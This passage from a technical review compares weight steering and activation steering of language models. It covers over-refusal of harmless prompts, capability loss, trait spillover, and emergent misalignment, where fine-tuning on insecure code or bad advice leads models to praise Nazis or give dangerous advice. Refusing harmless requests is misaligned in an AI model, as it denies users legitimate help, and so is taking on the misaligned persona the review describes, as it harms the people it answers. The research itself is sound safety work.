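Perin and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a comparison on familiar prompts. They applied their converted edit and the original vector at the same layer over a range of strengths. They tried adding the vector at the end of the layer and also at the attention output, where the edit acts. The edit still gave a better trade-off between the trait and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. They infer that the advantage comes from encoding the change in the weights.

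That inference goes too far. The edit adds $(a \cdot h)\,\bar s$ to the output of the attention matrix. Software that computed $a \cdot h$ for each token and added that multiple of $\bar s$ at the same point would produce identical text without changing the weights. In this experiment, the edit differs from the vector because the amount it adds depends on the input. The comparison does rule out the simplest way to close the gap, which would be to move the same constant vector to a better place.

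Steering at other places in the model is still worth trying. In Genadi and colleagues' work on sycophancy, steering selected attention heads was the only intervention that clearly beat its random control. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that adding a steering vector to the attention queries of Llama 3.1 8B improved its TruthfulQA results substantially more than LoRA did, at every training set size tested. However, the training sets were small sets of contrasting examples, which suit steering better than fine-tuning, and the paper presents LoRA as a reference point, not a full survey of fine-tuning. The experiment is also better evidence of how much each method learns from a few examples than of how well that learning carries over to unfamiliar prompts.

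Constant vectors can also generalise to unfamiliar prompts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on scattered hints, the test questions were quite unlike the training examples. Fixed vectors extracted from a LoRA generalised worse than the LoRA, but those trained from scratch did at least as well as it did. So a fixed vector that generalised well did exist, but the extraction had failed to find it.

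## What else changes when a model is steered?

Steering one trait often changes others. A model steered to refuse requests for help with crimes may also start refusing requests for recipes, get worse at following instructions, or change in personality. The best evidence comparing weight edits with activation additions is on over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. There is less evidence on lost capability, and most of the evidence on spillover between traits comes from activation steering.

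### Over-refusal on harmless prompts

To compare over-refusal fairly, researchers have to tune each method to refuse about the same share of harmful requests, then count how many harmless requests each one refuses. Kasliwal and colleagues set out to do this for six Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and five categories of harm. Each of the thirty pairings of model and category had 500 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

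Their main comparison covers four methods:

- Plain activation steering adds a refusal vector whatever the prompt.
- Conditional activation steering (CAST) adds the vector only if the prompt looks harmful.
- Weight steering on MLP outputs is contrastive weight steering that edits only the last matrix of each MLP.
- The circuit edit, their own method, changes only the 15% or 20% of those matrices' output channels that seem to matter most for refusal.

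These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on crime:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 1.2 |
| Activation steering | 84.6 | 25.0 |
| Conditional activation steering | 81.8 | 1.8 |
| Weight steering on MLP outputs | 86.0 | 15.4 |
| Weight steering on the circuit | 83.6 | 2.6 |

All four methods refuse between 81.8% and 86.0% of harmful prompts, so we can directly compare how often they refuse harmless ones (last column). Of the 500 harmless prompts, plain activation steering refuses 125, weight steering on MLP outputs refuses 77, the circuit edit refuses 13 and CAST refuses 9. The difference of four prompts between the last two could easily be chance. The selective method of each type refuses far fewer harmless prompts than the unselective one, so in this comparison selectivity mattered much more than whether the method acted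 on weights or activations.

Plain activation steering does even worse on Gemma-3-4B, where the model refuses 68.0% of harmless prompts along with 90.2% of the harmful crime prompts. But this baseline is weaker than it needs to be. Kasliwal and colleagues made the refusal vector by attaching refusals and agreeable openings to 100 ordinary instructions, so it contains nothing specific to crime. They also used one strength per model for all five categories, while each weight edit had its own training data and strength. For most models, including Gemma-3-4B, they looked for a setting at which the model refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. With a gentler setting, it would probably have refused fewer harmless prompts too.

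The harmless prompts are also easy to recognise as harmless. One asks for three adjectives that describe a day, and its crime-related counterpart asks for three words for plotting a heist. The unedited models refuse at most 1.4% of the harmless set. Prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, would be a harder test.

Some of the "harmful" prompts are harmful only under a strict policy. One health prompt, for example, asks for three words on feeling unwell, and one legal prompt asks for three terms defining a court verdict. Many developers would consider refusing these to be over-refusal. Results on the crime, hate and sexual categories are therefore better evidence of selectivity than results on health and legal.

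### How conditional steering decides when to act

Bruce Lee and colleagues introduced CAST in 2025. It uses the refusal vector $v$ along with a condition vector $c$, which points towards activations typical of harmful prompts. As the model reads the prompt, the software measures the cosine similarity between $c$ and the activation $h$ at an early layer. If the similarity passes a threshold $\theta$, the software adds the refusal vector at later layers:

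$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha v & \text{if the prompt passes the check} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, Kasliwal and colleagues ran the check at layer 6 with a threshold of 0.035 and steered layers 17 to 24. They chose the check layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold would trigger steering by searching for the combination that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts.

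You can estimate how often the check succeeds from the results for crime. If it passes a share $f$ of harmful prompts, and those prompts respond to the vector like the rest, the refusal rate should be

$$42.2 + f\,(84.6 - 42.2)$$

Setting this equal to CAST's 81.8% gives an $f$ of about 93%. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives about 2.5%. So the refusal vector is as indiscriminate as before, but the check means that very few harmless prompts are steered with it.

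CAST fails when its check misjudges which prompts to steer. For crime on Llama-3.2-1B, it refused 65.4% of harmful and 48.6% of harmless prompts, the same rates as plain activation steering, which suggests that every prompt passed the check. For sexual content on Llama-3.2-3B, few prompts, if any, seem to have passed. CAST refused only 9.8% of harmful prompts, and its refusals of harmless prompts stayed at the unedited model's 0.6%.

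You could also use this kind of check with weight edits, by keeping an edited and an unedited copy of the model and choosing between them, though you would lose the convenience of a single steered model. Kasliwal and colleagues compare conditional activation steering with unconditional weight edits, so we can't tell from their results how a conditional weight edit would perform.

### Choosing which weights to edit

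To make the circuit edit selective, Kasliwal and colleagues first estimate which MLP output channels affect refusal, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They run the model twice on the same harmful prompt, followed once by a refusal such as "I must politely decline" and once by an agreeable opening such as "Sure! Allow me to". They then estimate how much the model's next-token probabilities in the refusal run would change if one channel took its value from the agreeable run.

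Testing each channel separately would take far too long, since Llama-3.1-8B has 126,976 eligible channels. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the swaps together. Suppose a channel has a value of 3 in the refusal run and 1 in the agreeable run, and the measured output changes by 0.2 for each unit of change in the channel. The estimated effect is

$$(1 - 3) \times 0.2 = -0.4$$

and the channel scores 0.4, because only the size counts. The gradient can vary between the two runs, so the method averages it over three steps. Kasliwal and colleagues then average each channel's score over many prompts and select the top 15% or 20% across the whole model.

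The rest of the method is the same as contrastive weight steering, except that the two fine-tunes can change only the selected channels. Neither fine-tune uses harmless prompts, so training never directly penalises over-refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues limit it after training by choosing a steering strength that should keep refusals of harmless prompts below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal prompts.

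In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected channels lie mostly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer. Across pairs of categories, an average of 57% of the channels selected for either category are selected for both, compared with about 11% for two random selections of that size. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that the model uses much the same mechanism to refuse all five kinds of request. But they searched with the same refusals and agreeable openings in every category, so part of the overlap may come from channels that respond to the wording of those openings.

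As a control, they repeated the edit using the *lowest*-scoring channels, keeping the number of channels, the strength and the training data the same. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

| Category | Llama-3.1-8B: circuit | Llama-3.1-8B: lowest-scoring | Gemma-3-4B: circuit | Gemma-3-4B: lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
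| Crime | 2.6 / 83.6 | 1.2 / 65.0 | 2.8 / 90.8 | 2.8 / 79.8 |
| Hate | 1.0 / 83.6 | 1.0 / 74.6 | 1.2 / 91.0 | 0.6 / 87.0 |
| Health | 10.8 / 51.4 | 0.8 / 19.0 | 9.6 / 52.2 | 26.4 / 62.6 |
| Legal | 6.2 / 42.6 | 1.6 / 18.8 | 11.2 / 36.8 | 8.2 / 27.2 |
| Sexual | 7.2 / 63.8 | 1.8 / 46.2 | 3.2 / 74.2 | 3.2 / 70.6 |

With the circuit, Llama refuses about 20 percentage points more of the harmful prompts on average, so the scores do identify channels with more influence over refusal. On Gemma, the average gap is under 4 points. Even the lowest-scoring channels raise Llama's refusals of harmful sexual prompts from 8.4% to 46.2%.

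This control doesn't establish that the circuit is more selective. With the lowest-scoring channels edited, Llama also refuses fewer harmless prompts in four of the five categories, so that edit may just be weaker. To find out, you would have to strengthen it until both edits made the model refuse the same share of harmful prompts. Gemma's results in the crime and sexual categories come closer to a fair comparison, because both edits produce the same refusal rate on harmless prompts, while the circuit edit's refusal rate on harmful prompts is 11.0 and 3.6 points higher, respectively.

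Kasliwal and colleagues' control, weight steering on MLP outputs, differs from the circuit edit in training as well as in the choice of channels, though they present the channels as the only difference. According to their appendix, the MLP edit used LoRA, about 4,000 examples and 25 passes through the data, while the circuit edit changed the selected weights directly, with 700 prompts per category and 8 passes. These training differences could explain some of the gap between 15.4% and 2.6% over-refusal on crime.

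### Does the circuit edit beat the other methods?

Kasliwal and colleagues claim that at matched rates of harmful refusal, the circuit edit is better than activation steering, conditional steering and weight steering without the circuit. Their results support the weaker claim that the circuit edit often has a good balance of refusals and avoids CAST's worst failures, but other methods sometimes do as well or better.

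The two methods are only loosely matched. On the health prompts, Llama-3.2-3B refuses 80.2% of the harmful set with plain activation steering and 24.2% with the circuit edit. With a gap that large, a difference in over-refusal is weak evidence of which method is more selective.

The comparison with CAST also goes both ways:

| Model and category | CAST: harmless / harmful refused (%) | Circuit edit: harmless / harmful refused (%) |
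|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, crime | 48.6 / 65.4 | 6.6 / 84.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B, sexual | 16.6 / 59.6 | 3.2 / 74.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, sexual | 2.6 / 68.6 | 1.2 / 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, health | 1.8 / 45.2 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, health | 0.2 / 28.8 | 8.4 / 24.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, health | 2.2 / 51.8 | 0.6 / 14.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, legal | 2.2 / 47.4 | 11.8 / 36.2 |

The circuit edit does clearly better in the first three rows. CAST is better on both measures for Llama-3.2-3B on health and Gemma-3-12B on legal. For Gemma-3-12B on health, the model refuses over three times as many harmful prompts with CAST as with the circuit edit, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts is only 1.6 points higher. CAST's advantages here are all in health and legal, the two categories where it is least clear that a model should refuse.

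Models with the circuit edit refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than models with weight steering on MLP outputs in at least eight of the thirty pairings. In three pairings, the circuit edit is worse on at least one of these measures and better on neither. In most of the rest, it is better on one and worse on the other.

Kasliwal and colleagues leave full contrastive weight steering, which edits every linear layer, out of the main comparison because they consider it uniformly weaker. But their headline results for it use a strength of 1.5, where over-refusal has already risen sharply in three of the five categories. At a strength of 1, with no tuning, it compares well on Gemma-3-4B. Each cell again gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

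| Category | CAST | Weight steering, all linear layers | Weight steering, MLP outputs | Weight steering, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 19.4 / 78.4 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 3.0 / 83.0 | 2.8 / 90.8 |
| Hate | 15.0 / 89.4 | 1.0 / 86.4 | 1.0 / 85.0 | 1.2 / 91.0 |
| Health | 5.4 / 42.0 | 4.2 / 47.2 | 12.4 / 52.4 | 9.6 / 52.2 |
| Legal | 15.6 / 44.8 | 3.2 / 23.8 | 6.4 / 34.0 | 11.2 / 36.8 |
| Sexual | 16.6 / 59.6 | 3.6 / 83.0 | 3.4 / 75.0 | 3.2 / 74.2 |

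The circuit edit doesn't beat the full edit on both measures in any category. For sexual content, the full edit's refusal rate is 8.8 points higher than the circuit edit's on harmful prompts and only 0.4 points higher on harmless ones. The full edit beats CAST on both measures for crime, health and sexual content. Its main weakness is that over-refusal rises sharply at slightly higher strengths.

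Every result comes from a single random seed. The tables show that the methods do not rank consistently enough across the thirty pairings to rule out noise, although Kasliwal and colleagues argue that they do. The circuit edit's own results can also vary a lot. For Llama-3.2-3B on crime, the main results give refusal rates of 67.0% on harmful prompts and 10.8% on harmless ones, while an appendix gives 81.2% and 1.4% for the same method, model and category. The appendix figures are also better on both measures for hate, health and sexual content.

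A change in strength alone probably can't explain this, because more strength usually raises both kinds of refusal. The two sets of runs may have used different training settings. The difference between them is larger than many of the differences between methods.

The appendix figures come from an experiment on merging edits. For Gemma-3-4B, one edit for sexual content and one for health each refused about 6% of harmless prompts. The merged edit refused only 1.6%, while refusals of sexual prompts fell from 88.2% to 82.2% and refusals of health prompts from 53.0% to 39.6%. Kasliwal and colleagues infer that merging makes the edits more selective. Their rule averages the two edits where both change a channel, and halves an edit where only one does. In both cases the result is

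$$\Delta\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\Delta\theta_1 + \Delta\theta_2}{2}$$

The merged model has each edit at half strength, which alone may explain why over-refusal fell. A fair control would apply each edit on its own at half strength.

### Capability on standard benchmarks

A model could also become less capable without refusing anything, which is harder to notice than over-refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues tested the circuit edit on MMLU, GSM8K (school-level maths problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions). The ranges below cover the edits for all five categories.

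| Test | Llama-3.1-8B: unedited / edited (%) | Gemma-3-4B: unedited / edited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.1 / 62.3–64.1 | 53.2 / 52.6–54.7 |
| GSM8K | 84.4 / 83.2–84.3 | 78.2 / 75.7–77.1 |
| IFEval | 73.9 / 65.4–74.3 | 74.3 / 73.4–75.2 |

Knowledge and maths scores hardly change. The largest loss is in Llama's score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following. It falls by 8.5 points with the sexual-content edit and by 5 points with the health and legal edits. Llama also refuses more harmless prompts with these three edits than with the others. The crime and hate edits, which cause less over-refusal, change its IFEval score by less than a point. Llama probably loses some of the IFEval points by refusing to answer questions.

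The MMLU scores may not be very informative. The unedited Gemma-2-9B scores 33.4%, where random guessing among four options would give 25%, and the sexual-content edit raises its score to 41.0%. Training a model to refuse sexual requests is unlikely to improve its knowledge of subjects like history or chemistry. This model's scores probably depend partly on whether it answers in the expected format, which an edit could make more or less likely.

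These tests cover only the circuit edit, so they don't show whether weight steering reduces capability more than activation steering does. The closest to a direct comparison is Perin and colleagues' MMLU test, where their converted edit did better than the original vector.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 models and measured side effects more broadly. They tested language understanding, knowledge, maths, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), social bias and truthfulness. They ran the tests that needed less compute for 500 target concepts and the more demanding ones for 50. For each concept, they compared the steered model with the unsteered one, and they averaged the drops in performance.

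In both models that Yang and colleagues tested, any activation method that beat prompting at expressing the target concept also caused more side effects. On the 9-billion-parameter model, the A-PSR method raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2 but caused an average loss of 0.12 on their normalised scale. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, and trained methods tended to have better trade-offs than vectors computed without training.

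An average like this can hide a serious problem. If steering leaves five abilities unchanged but badly weakens resistance to jailbreaks, the average loss may still look small. A developer should look at the individual scores, especially those for safety.

### Spillover between traits

Steering a model toward a trait that sounds harmless can make it less safe. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 25 personalities through system prompts and, separately, through activation steering, then sent about 380 harmful requests and used a classifier to count unsafe answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 81.8% of the requests when steered toward a highly conscientious and agreeable personality, compared with 3.8% when a prompt described the same personality and 3.3% with no personality.

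Conscientiousness may not be the only cause of the unsafe answers. Steering Llama produced 61.8% unsafe answers on average across all the personalities, so much of the problem seems to come from steering this model at this strength in almost any direction. The effect also depends on the model. On Gemma-3-27B and two Qwen 3.5 models, steering produced 3.5% to 10.8% unsafe answers on average, well below the 25% to 32% for system prompts.

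To address the worry about steering strength, Li and colleagues repeated the test on Llama at a quarter of the original strength. Steering then produced unsafe answers less often than prompting did, but the ranking of personalities still reversed, with those safest under prompting among the most dangerous under steering. The rank correlation was −0.90 (p = 0.037), but it is based on only five personalities.

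Their partial explanation is that Llama's conscientiousness vector points away from its refusal direction, so adding it moves the activations away from refusal. If this held in general, developers could screen a vector by checking it against the refusal direction before using it.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested that idea and many other possible interactions in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They measured how steering each of 67 behaviours, ranging from concision to spotting harmful intent, changed all the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma-3-4B, they added each vector at layer 16 of 34.

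For each vector, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths, with four samples at each strength. A judge model then scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. To measure each side effect, they fitted a straight line to the behaviour's score against strength and multiplied the slope by the width of the range tested. For instance, if concision rises by 0.05 points per unit of strength over a range of 4 units, the side effect is 0.2 points. About three-quarters of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, and the analysis of side effects uses only those.

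Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, or between a third and a half of the pairs tested. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Some vectors affected far more behaviours than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

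A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in steering's side effects, and it mostly separates detailed, proactive answers from terse ones. Many steering vectors therefore make the model elaborate more or less, whatever their intended purpose. Response length accounts for at most 19% of the measured side effects, so the pattern isn't just a matter of length. About half of the significant side effects stay roughly the same after the pattern is removed.

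The similarity between steering directions explains at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even using the best of several measures. A vector that pointed more towards the refusal direction was also no more likely to increase refusal. Ong and colleagues didn't test Llama, so Li and colleagues could be right about their model, but checking a vector against the refusal direction isn't a safe general rule.

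The similarity between two steering vectors can't fully predict how steering towards one behaviour affects the other, because similarity is symmetric and the effects may not be. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these.

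This can happen because the direction that causes a behaviour may differ from the direction that shows its presence. Suppose the steering vectors are (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for disclosure. Suppose also that later in the model, you can read off thoroughness as the dot product of the activation with (1, −0.5), and disclosure as its dot product with (0.5, 1). Then adding each vector has these effects:

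| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness, (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure, (0, 1) | −0.5 | 1 |

Both vectors do what they should, and the cosine similarity between them is zero. Yet thoroughness raises disclosure, while disclosure lowers thoroughness.

Ong and colleagues use the same idea to predict side effects before steering. From ordinary, unsteered text, they learn a matrix $W$ that predicts activations a few layers after the steering point. They also train a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$. The predicted effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

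$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\; r_j \rangle$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector and the angle brackets mean the dot product. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. It was less useful for predicting size, which depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes under any steering.

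Language models produced all these scores, which is a real weakness. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but when people rated fifteen of the behaviours without knowing how the model had been steered, their ordering matched the judge's on only four. The map is therefore stronger evidence of widespread spillover than of an interaction between any particular pair of behaviours.

Kasliwal and colleagues have no comparable map for weight steering, and there may not be one yet. The closest result is their SORRY-Bench test, in which an edit for one category of harm also raised refusals in the others. The test measures only refusal, across several topics, so it doesn't show whether an edit for refusal makes a model terser, less honest or less agreeable.

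Weight edits may cause some of the same spillover. Perin and colleagues' converted edit adds a varying amount of the original steering vector, so it probably has many of that vector's side effects. Contrastive weight steering learns its own changes across many layers, so its side effects could be quite different. Mapping those side effects for 67 behaviours would take 134 fine-tunes per model, plus roughly the 128,000 answers per model that Ong and colleagues generated. A smaller map of about ten behaviours, including refusal and honesty, would be enough to answer the most important questions.

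## Can either route undo or prevent misalignment learned in fine-tuning?

Activation methods often reduce misalignment that a model has learned in fine-tuning, but they rarely remove it. They can do more when applied during training. In one experiment, the model never became broadly misaligned, but it didn't learn its assigned task either. There is less evidence on weight edits, and it is mostly negative. It also comes from edits that differ in important ways from contrastive weight steering.

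### The experiment behind emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from narrow bad examples to broadly harmful behaviour.

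To measure misalignment, a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's group found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley's group presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself.

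The amount of misalignment also depends on the training method and data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on insecure code and got 3.4% misaligned answers with LoRA but 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave 21.7%. Many later experiments use bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports because it produces more misalignment to study.

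Drake and Eberstadt explain the spread of misalignment as a shortcut. A model can fit the bad examples by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming a generally worse character, and the second may take a smaller change. They measured how the training loss (how badly the model predicts the training answers) changed as they moved the activations towards a "misaligned persona". The slope was −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. Moving towards the persona therefore helped the model fit the insecure code, though much of the benefit wasn't specific to insecure code.

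### Is there one direction to remove?

A single vector could correct many models if they all became misaligned in the same way. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately fine-tuned models developed similar misalignment directions, but later measurements are mixed. Nadaf compared the average activation changes in three fine-tunes of Qwen 2.5 14B on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The changes had a similarity index of 0.90, against 0.11 for random LoRAs. Drake and Eberstadt compared four datasets in the 32-billion-parameter model and found cosine similarities of only 0.03 to 0.27, against 0.75 to 0.84 for retraining on the same data with new random seeds.

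Much of this disagreement may come from how they measured similarity. Drake and Eberstadt first rescaled the activations to discount directions in which all text varies a lot, which cut the similarity for the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. They also compared misaligned answers with aligned ones, while Nadaf measured the whole average change from fine-tuning, which could include changes in the style of the answers.

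*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five highest-ranked attention heads were at the same locations in all three fine-tunes of a smaller Qwen model.

Another way to look for a usable direction is to measure how fine-tuning changes a model's activations and add the average change to the original model. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* by running both models on the same prompts and taking the difference between their activations. Adding the resulting vector made the original model broadly misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports that adding an average change of this kind caused significantly more misalignment than adding a random vector.

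These results don't show that the vector reproduces the whole fine-tune. Cao and colleagues added it at three times its measured size, and they tested the model on harmful requests, where a model can score badly just by refusing less often. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) took the average change that fine-tuning made to activations on training prompts, added it to the activations for new prompts, and compared the results with the fine-tuned model's activations. The addition brought the activations closer to the fine-tuned model's at layer 32 of 64, but not always at the last layer. They didn't test what the steered model would write.

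### Correcting a finished model through its activations

You can subtract a fixed misalignment vector as the model runs, or you can remove however much of that direction is present. Removing it is called ablation. For a direction $u$ of length one, ablation replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

If $u = (1, 0)$, ablation turns both (4, 2) and (1, 2) into (0, 2). Subtracting a fixed (2, 0) would give (2, 2) and (−1, 2), which removes too little from the first vector and too much from the second.

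Drake and Eberstadt ablated the misalignment direction in a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8% with ablation in the most effective group of layers, and to 3.1% with ablation in every layer, though this also made the answers less coherent. Ablating a random direction had almost no effect, and neither did ablating the direction from a model trained on insecure code, so at least in this case, one direction wouldn't have corrected both models. Nadaf's ablation at run time removed 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%).

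A vector from the original, aligned model can partly correct a misaligned fine-tune. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty with a vector from the original model lowered that rate and partly restored the alignment scores. This is useful if you have the original model but don't know what went wrong in the fine-tuning.

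The one comparison of activation steering with a change to the weights is in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), though the change is ordinary retraining. Further fine-tuning on harmless answers reduced misalignment in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model more than subtracting a steering vector did, but neither method eliminated it.

### Subtracting misalignment from the weights

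To correct a fine-tuned checkpoint, you would subtract a weight direction $w$ from it, but choosing $w$ is difficult. Subtracting everything the fine-tune changed restores the original model and removes any useful skill learned in fine-tuning. Contrastive weight steering would instead build $w$ from a misaligned fine-tune and an aligned one. In Perin and colleagues' tests, this kind of subtraction almost eliminated evil answers induced by a system prompt. Misalignment from fine-tuning may be harder to remove because it is in the weights.

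Nadaf tried three other weight edits, starting from the persona directions that contrasting system prompts had revealed in the original model's activations:

- Subtracting the part of the fine-tune's weight change that lay along the persona directions did not reduce misalignment. This part made up only 0.3% of the change.
- An edit meant to remove the misaligned disposition, while keeping the ability to portray a bad character on request, damaged the ability more than the disposition.
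- Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the matrices that write to the residual stream, then added the persona vector at run time. The smallest dose that brought misalignment back was the same as before the edit.

The last test is hard to pass. Adding the persona directions made even the original model, which had no bad fine-tuning, give up to 45.4% misaligned answers. An edited model can therefore fail because its later layers still respond to an added direction, even if its own weights no longer produce it.

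The three failures also aren't independent, because Nadaf found the persona in the weights the same way each time, by transferring the activation directions to the matrices' outputs, and fine-tuning mostly changed other weight directions. The measurements used the probabilities of prepared answers, not text the models wrote.

Contrastive weight steering gets its direction from fine-tuning, so it should have a better chance of finding the weights that matter. Nadaf came closer to this method by taking a set of directions from the actual weight changes in the three misaligned fine-tunes, but never removed those directions from a finished model.

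### Why adding a bad trait in training can keep it out of the weights

Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it before deployment. This might work because the vector already pushes the model toward the trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to move in that direction.

Suppose the training answers call for a trait level of 3, and the original model supplies 0. Let $w$ now be the amount that the weights learn to supply, and $c$ the amount that the steering vector supplies. A simple training loss is

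$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - w - c)^2$$

and its slope with respect to the weights' contribution is

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = w + c - 3$$

Without steering, the slope starts at −3, so training raises $w$ to 3. If the vector already supplies 3, the slope starts at zero, and the model fits the trait in the training answers without changing $w$. Training can still change other weights to learn the rest of the task.

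| Amount added by the vector in training ($c$) | Amount the weights learn ($w$) | Trait level with the vector left in | Trait level after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Removing the vector leaves only what the weights have learned. If it stayed in, the model would show the full trait in every row.

The first row shows that the seemingly obvious approach, steering away from a bad trait during training, can strengthen the trait. The weights have to learn more of it to make up for what the steering subtracts. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice, steering away from misalignment during training raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three random seeds. With random vectors of the same size, the rates were only 15.5% to 19.4%.

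In a real model, the trait may not lie along one direction, and different training examples may require different amounts of it. A fixed vector then supplies only part of what is required to produce the training answers, and fine-tuning can change the weights to supply the rest.

### How well preventative steering works

Chen and Andy Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserves refusals. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers and on answers with made-up facts (hallucinations), while adding the matching persona vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the fine-tuned models' trait scores ranged from 89% to 100%. The table gives the trait scores after training at strength 3 and the share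 of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded at strengths 0 and 3.

| Model | Sycophancy: trait score (%) | Sycophancy: harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Hallucination: trait score (%) | Hallucination: harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.8 | 20 → 14 | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.4 | 48 → 48 | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

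Preventative steering clearly helped against sycophancy in Llama, but most of the trait remained in the other cases. The answers stayed coherent, and MMLU changed by at most 2.1 points over each range of strengths.

Refusals changed much more than hallucination did. Training on hallucinated answers had made the models far more willing to help with harmful requests, and adding the hallucination vector prevented most of that damage. In the sycophancy runs, the safety tests gave conflicting results. Qwen 2.5 14B's HarmBench score ended where it began, but the share of unsafe XSTest requests it answered rose from 42% to 59%. Testing only the target trait and general knowledge would have missed both effects.

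Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also tested subtraction at run time, which kept trait scores below 6%, but they applied it to the original models, which had never learned the trait from bad data. This is a much easier task, so the results don't show that correction works better than prevention.

### Ablating a concept while the model trains

Unlike preventative steering, ablating a direction during training would hold the trait level in the example above at zero, whatever the weights were. The slope with respect to $w$ would also be zero, so training couldn't strengthen that direction. But the training answers would still exhibit the trait, so the model might learn to produce it another way.

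Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They ablated chosen directions throughout training, then tested the model without the ablation. By Drake and Eberstadt's account, it cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Drake and Eberstadt's own version, run with one seed, ablated a single direction. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction, and the model still learned most of the insecure coding.

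Nadaf got the largest effect, cutting misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0% by ablating four persona directions at each of several layers during training. Ablating random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model's success at its assigned task, giving bad advice in one field, fell from 0.902 to zero. This loss is hard to judge because the task was itself a form of misalignment. Nadaf also couldn't rule out that the ablation had removed the model's ability to portray a bad character.

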